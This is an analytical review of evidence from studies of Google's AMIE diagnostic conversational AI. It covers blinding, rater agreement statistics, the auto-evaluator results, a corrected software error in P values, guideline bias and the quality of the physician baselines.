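AMIE's lead from the simulated studies had disappeared, but the reason is unclear. The clinicians could talk to patients normally, without the handicap of typing. Unlike AMIE, they could also examine patients and read their medical records. They had AMIE's transcript too, so this was closer to a comparison between AMIE and clinicians assisted by AMIE. The clinicians were also a mixed group: of the 100 patients, 62 had appointments with senior physicians, 26 with physicians in training and 12 with nurse practitioners.

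The anonymous referee would have predicted the result on cost. Brodeur and colleagues thought that AMIE rightly kept more possibilities open because it had less information about each patient, and so proposed a less economical set of tests. They may be right, and access to the records might fix the problem. But AMIE may also tend to order too many tests, which the earlier simulated studies would hardly have revealed because they included so few disease-free cases. This study can't separate the two explanations because it didn't directly measure false alarms.

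The patients mostly rated AMIE well, but lower than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledged that the gap may reflect "fundamental limitations" of simulated examinations. Part of the gap may instead have arisen because real patients have private information to protect, and because these patients knew they were typing to an AI system, whereas the actors in the first study were not told which consultations were AMIE's.

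The clinic study also recruited few of the people critics worried about most. Participants had to have English listed as their primary language and use a computer rather than a phone, so the study did not test the weakness found with the simulated personalities. It excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

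Google announced the Lancet publication in a post by Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The preprint supports that idea largely with interviews of 20 patients and the ten clinicians who had seen the most participants. Clinicians said they could build rapport faster and that patients arrived better prepared. These are informed opinions, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the visits went better than they would have otherwise.

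### The randomized trial

A trial now under way could provide that comparison. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced a study with Included Health, an American telemedicine provider. It will recruit real patients across the United States and compare conversational AI with standard clinical practice. The study was awaiting ethical approval at the time, and Google said in June that it had launched.

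The trial's results are still to come, and they may not settle the argument about AMIE itself. Schaekermann and Chen described a system that draws on AMIE and two other Google projects: a health coach that uses data from wearable devices and an agent that helps people find health information. A good result would be evidence for that combined system, used within Included Health's service. What it showed about AMIE's diagnostic skill would depend on how much the system relies on AMIE.

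## Who judged the consultations, and whether they could tell AMIE from a doctor

Nearly all the results of the first AMIE study depend on human judgement. Actors and specialists scored the conversations, and even top-k accuracy required a specialist to decide whether a listed diagnosis matched the answer key. The referees therefore asked who the judges were, how closely they agreed and whether they could tell which consultations were AMIE's.

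### What "double-blind" meant

Tu and colleagues described their study as a "double-blind crossover study". It was a crossover because each scenario went to both AMIE and a physician, and double-blind in the sense that the researchers told neither the actors nor the specialists which was which. They also had AMIE and the physicians hide their identity, and they delayed AMIE's replies, but the actors and specialists could still have worked out which was which.

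In a second review, Szolovits wrote that the researchers had missed an opportunity, "in the spirit of Turing", to ask the actors whether they thought they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. (In Alan Turing's test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.) Tu and colleagues replied that this was out of scope because they were measuring the quality of AMIE's consultations, not its ability to pass for human. Although the paper's abstract calls the study double-blind, they added that actors, if asked, "often would have been able to distinguish" the two.

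The actors had ample clues for telling AMIE from a doctor. AMIE's messages were longer and more orderly, and each actor discussed the same case once with AMIE and once with a doctor. With 20 actors and 159 scenarios, each actor had about 16 conversations, enough to notice a pattern. The specialists probably had an even easier clue in the completed forms, which they read along with both consultations for each case. AMIE's form always listed ten diagnoses, about twice the physicians' average.

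A correct guess could raise or lower the ratings. An actor who suspected that a sympathetic message came from a machine might rate it lower for seeming insincere. Another might be impressed that a machine could write it at all, or might give the ratings that the study's sponsor seemed to want. The Boston clinic's patients knew they were using an AI system and gave lower ratings, but this doesn't show that knowing lowers ratings, because those patients differed from the actors in too many other ways.

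Because the researchers didn't record the actors' guesses, nobody can say how large the bias was or whether it favored AMIE or the doctors. With recorded guesses, they could have compared the ratings of actors who guessed right and wrong, but the results would have been hard to interpret because an unusually good or bad consultation might have prompted the guess.

Diagnostic accuracy is less exposed to this problem than empathy. A specialist who recognises AMIE's list still has to check whether it includes the diagnosis, such as angina, in an answer key that somebody else wrote. The specialist could show favouritism when a listed diagnosis is only closely related to the correct one, but Tu and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter and looser definitions of a match, and AMIE stayed ahead. Empathy ratings have no answer key, so a judge's feelings about machines can affect them directly.

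### Specialists judging generalists

The anonymous referee objected to the use of specialists as judges. Specialists see selected patients who are much more likely to be ill, so they may expect more tests and more disease than a generalist would. The referee also thought that generalists tend to communicate in a more patient-centred way and have more experience rating trainees on this.

Tu and colleagues replied that the actors' ratings already represented the patient's point of view. They said diagnostic accuracy did not depend on a specialist's sense of how common a disease is, because the centres that wrote the scenarios had set the correct diagnoses. They also argued that specialists know the conditions in their field best and would therefore be the harshest judges of history-taking. In their view, using specialists "did not introduce bias between groups", because the same specialists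 scored both AMIE and the doctors.

The point about diagnostic accuracy is right, but the last reply doesn't follow. A common standard can still favour one side if it rewards something that side does more often. For example, if specialists like long lists of possibilities and thorough investigation, they will prefer AMIE's approach to that of a generalist who is content to wait. AMIE and the physicians could both recommend waiting, and specialists could reward that choice when they rated escalation, treatment and follow-up. But the specialists still decided when waiting was appropriate.

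The judges in the 2026 video study were PCPs, and they too scored AMIE above the physicians. That study used a different model and different cases, but it now seems unlikely that AMIE's lead came mainly from having specialists as judges.

### How far the specialists agreed

In the version the referees first saw, one specialist scored each case. The anonymous referee called the lack of any check on reliability "a major weakness for all expert rater outcomes". The researchers then had three specialists rate each case and found that AMIE still led when they used the median rating, or the majority vote for yes-or-no questions.

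Tu and colleagues also reported that agreement among the three specialists was "substantial" or "almost perfect" on 31 of the 32 axes and "moderate" on the other, eliciting a patient's medication history. These labels make the agreement sound more impressive than it was, because of what the researchers measured.

For each axis, they reduced every specialist's ratings of a case to one yes-or-no question: did this specialist rate AMIE at least as well as the physician? They then calculated Randolph's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with what would happen if everyone answered by tossing a coin. With two possible answers, the formula is

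κ = (P − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2P − 1,

where P is the proportion of pairs of specialists who gave the same answer. A kappa above 0.6 counts as substantial, so it requires more than 80% of pairs to agree.

Ties count in AMIE's favour here, so a specialist who thought AMIE far better counts as agreeing with one who saw no difference. A high kappa is also easy to reach when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose each specialist rated AMIE at least as highly as the physician in 90% of cases, with the remaining 10% scattered at random. Two specialists would then agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and kappa would be 0.64, which is classed as "substantial" agreement even though they share no view about which consultations the physician handled better.

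The researchers chose this measure because specialists rarely rated AMIE below the physician, which can make other agreement statistics misleadingly low. That is a fair reason, and the result supports the claim that AMIE was seldom worse, but it provides little evidence about whether specialists agreed that AMIE was better.

The same reply includes a less prominent but more informative analysis of how often an individual specialist's verdict (AMIE better, a tie, or the physician better) matched the verdict from the median ratings on four communication axes. The chance column shows the agreement expected from someone who guessed at random but knew how common each verdict was.

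| | Individual specialists | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Showing empathy | 73.0% | 58.9% |
| Seeking and addressing concerns | 70.0% | 54.5% |
| Maintaining patient welfare | 66.5% | 51.5% |
| Confirming knowledge and understanding | 71.7% | 54.3% |

The specialists' agreement with the median rating was 14 to 17 percentage points above chance. Each specialist's own rating presumably counted towards the median, so agreement between independent specialists would be lower. This much disagreement is normal for a quality like empathy. Most of the random disagreement averages out over 159 cases, but a shared preference, such as for long, tidy answers, would not.

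### A questionnaire that nobody had validated

The researchers assembled their scoring system from published criteria after interviewing examiners in Canada and India. They tried it out until clinicians in the United States, India and the UK applied it similarly. Tu and colleagues acknowledged to the referee that it was not a validated instrument. To validate it, researchers would have to show, for example, that doctors known to communicate well score higher on it, or that patients of high-scoring doctors understand their treatment better.

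The way the researchers built the actors' questionnaire also affects the tally. One of their sources, a review of good practice in medical interviews, has six broad categories, and only one, fostering the relationship, was suitable for the actors to rate. The researchers split it into separate questions, such as whether the doctor showed interest in the patient as a person, seemed open and honest, and built rapport. An actor who liked AMIE would probably have scored it higher on all of these, so "25 of 26 axes" represents far fewer than 25 independent findings.

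### List length and the automated scorer

The anonymous referee also pointed out that few patients in primary care need a list of ten possible diagnoses. To check whether longer lists had inflated AMIE's accuracy, the researchers counted only as many of AMIE's first diagnoses as the physician had listed for the same scenario. This barely changed AMIE's accuracy, and its lead remained significant at every value of k. List length therefore doesn't explain AMIE's lead in diagnosis, though it may have helped AMIE on the separate rating for how comprehensive the list was.

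The auto-evaluator's results are harder to dismiss. The auto-evaluator was Med-PaLM 2, a Google model for answering medical questions, which checked whether each listed diagnosis meant the same as the correct one. The table gives the P values Tu and colleagues reported for AMIE's lead over the physicians.

| | Specialists | Auto-evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0.0017 | 0.14 |
| Top-2 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |
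| Top-3 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| Top-4 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |

The auto-evaluator thus found no significant advantage for AMIE in the first three places, which matter most to a patient. The paper reports that the auto-evaluator's results "align well" with the specialists' despite marginal differences in accuracy. The general trends do align, but one of those differences determines whether the top-1 result is significant.

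The most likely explanation is that the auto-evaluator made more mistakes than the specialists. Its decisions about individual diagnoses agreed only moderately with theirs (a kappa of 0.555, on a version of the statistic that allows for how common each answer is), and random mistakes tend to shrink a real difference. P values of 0.06 and 0.07 are also weak evidence that AMIE had no lead. Still, the auto-evaluator was matching disease names and had no obvious bias towards either side, while the specialists had read the conversations. A small part of AMIE's top-1 lead could have come from specialists giving it the benefit of the doubt.

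### Three visits instead of one

People made many of the same arguments about *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which Valentin Liévin and colleagues published in Nature in June 2026. The researchers had run the experiment in November 2024 with a version of AMIE built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. One part of the system talked to the patient while a slower part searched clinical guidelines and drafted a treatment plan.

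*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* used 100 scenarios, each with three visits by text chat. The visits were usually about two days apart, and new information, such as test results, emerged as the case went on. As in the first study, actors took every scenario to both AMIE and a physician without being told which was which. The 21 primary care physicians, from Canada and India, could take notes and reread the earlier conversations. Specialists judged the plans on 15 axes after each visit.

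Nature published the referees' reports and the authors' replies under the paper's earlier title, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. They include the full results for those 15 axes, seven of which are in the table below. Each cell shows the percentage of plans that specialists rated favourably, with AMIE first and the physicians second. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

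| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95 / 72* | 96 / 80* | 98 / 81* |
| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87 / 66* | 90 / 62* | 94 / 71* |
| Treatments precise enough | 96 / 62* | 95 / 65* | 95 / 67* |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91 / 78* | 93 / 75* | 97 / 79* |
| Free of significant error | 96 / 90 | 96 / 91 | 98 / 89* |
| Inappropriate tests avoided | 91 / 82 | 91 / 86 | 88 / 90 |
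| Applicable guidelines selected | 91 / 87 | 92 / 94 | 91 / 92 |

AMIE's largest leads were in the precision of its treatments and in recommending appropriate ones. It had no significant lead at any visit in avoiding inappropriate tests, which bears on the worry that it orders too many. As in the first study, one specialist judged each case in the initial submission, and the researchers increased this to three after a referee asked about agreement between specialists.

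The researchers also gave AMIE and PCPs a multiple-choice test on medicines, and AMIE did better on the harder questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model AMIE is built on, had drafted those questions. Cheng-Kuang Wu, a referee who signed the reports, asked whether that gave AMIE an advantage. Liévin and colleagues answered that they had discarded questions the model could answer without looking anything up, and that pharmacists had revised the rest and independently chosen the correct answers. Models from other companies also beat the basic version of Gemini 1.5 Flash on the test, and Wu accepted the response.

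### Forty-five tests and a software error

Fifteen axes over three visits make 45 statistical tests. If AMIE and the physicians were equal, about two of the 45 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. An anonymous referee raised this problem and questioned one result in particular. Follow-up advice was appropriate in 100% of AMIE's plans and 98% of the physicians', with p < 0.001, but a gap of two cases in 100 can't be that significant.

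The referee was right to be suspicious. While preparing their reply, the researchers found a software error that had affected five of the 45 tests. They had used McNemar's test, which counts only scenarios in which one side got a favourable rating and the other did not. With the new ratings, the follow-up question at the second visit had three such scenarios, all in AMIE's favour. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the correct P value is 0.25. The software had produced a value with 28 zeros after the decimal point. After the correction, two of the five results were no longer significant.

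The main results did not depend on the error. The researchers had adjusted their P values to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After the correction, 26 of the 45 tests were significant, all in AMIE's favour, so one or two of them may be false positives. Some of the differences are too large to be due to chance. At the first visit, for example, only AMIE's treatments were precise enough in 35 scenarios, while only the physician's were in two.

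### British guidelines for Canadian and Indian doctors

The same referee asked whether it was fair to mark physicians from India and Canada against guidelines from the UK. Liévin and colleagues replied that doctors elsewhere use or adapt these guidelines, but they conceded that the physicians in the study may not have known them well from everyday practice. The physicians could consult all the guidelines throughout the study, with no time limit after each conversation.

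Access to the guidelines is only a partial remedy. A doctor who has treated a condition one way for nine years, the group's median experience, will not necessarily look up the British guidance. But the physicians selected applicable guidelines about as often as AMIE did, so they were evidently able to find the right documents. Their plans just followed the guidelines less closely. Some of that gap may reflect sound local practice, but nobody has re-marked the plans against Canadian or Indian guidelines to find out.

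Because the researchers had designed the cases around the same British guidance, the guideline problem also affects the more general ratings, though less. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center questioned judging by adherence to guidelines in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management using simulations* (2026), a collection of expert comments. He said that such "orthodoxy" may not be an advantage in practice, where doctors often have to adapt to the individual patient.

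### Was the physician baseline good enough?

The sharpest exchange was about the quality of the physicians. The first referee, a physician, had asked for the transcripts, and the researchers supplied two complete scenarios. The referee found one doctor's behaviour "highly questionable". In a case of rheumatoid arthritis, the doctor had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The referee showed the transcript to other physicians, who were also concerned. The referee thought the doctor in the second scenario behaved much more like a real doctor.

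Liévin and colleagues replied that they had picked the two scenarios to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides. They argued that doctors vary in real life too, and that a simulated examination probably exaggerates this. They added the marks for both scenarios, in which the second doctor scored higher, as the referee had judged. They also listed faults in AMIE's work, including too much technical language and some recommendations that the guidelines it cited did not support.

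This defence is reasonable but incomplete. One poor consultation in 100 would hardly affect the averages, and the specialists had noticed that it was poor. But the reply doesn't show how many of the other 98 were like it. If many were, AMIE beat doctors who were performing well below their usual standard, perhaps because they were typing to an actor and had little at stake.

The referee also tried AMIE and found that it was slow and asked many questions, like "a medical student without diagnostic abilities". The authors blamed shared servers for the delays and pointed out that blinded actors and specialists had preferred AMIE's conversations. One physician's impression shouldn't outweigh those ratings, but it raises the possibility that the scoring rewarded thoroughness more than well-chosen questions.

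In the third round the referee still felt unable to assess the paper without seeing the scenarios and responses, and Wu also urged the authors to release them. The authors agreed to publish all 120 scenarios, 100 from the study and 20 used during development, together with AMIE's conversations and answers. The file runs to 2,483 pages. The referee called it an excellent contribution.

The release does not include the physicians' responses. The authors said that publishing them would require new contracts with each of the more than 20 clinicians. Outsiders can check whether the cases were realistic and AMIE's plans were sensible, but they can check the physicians' responses for only two scenarios. They also can't run AMIE, which led Valencia to say that independent evaluation was impossible. Other researchers can still use the scenarios to test their own models or a new group of physicians.

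### Other reactions to the 2026 study

The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any of AMIE's additions, outperformed the tested version of AMIE on conversational skills in a simulated rerun scored by a language model.

Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at Oxford, warned in the comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain against headlines saying that such models "outperform doctors", noting that an examination with actors differs from everyday healthcare. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield thought the study methodologically careful and its correction for multiple tests sound. But Xing criticised it for returning to simulation after the study with real patients, and for not addressing that earlier study's finding that doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE.

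The researchers ran the simulated study in 2024, before the clinic study began, so the order of publication is misleading. But they had time to discuss the clinic results before publication. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* summarises those results, reporting that AMIE's and the doctors' plans were similar in quality, with no significant differences in appropriateness or safety. It omits the two measures on which the doctors did better.
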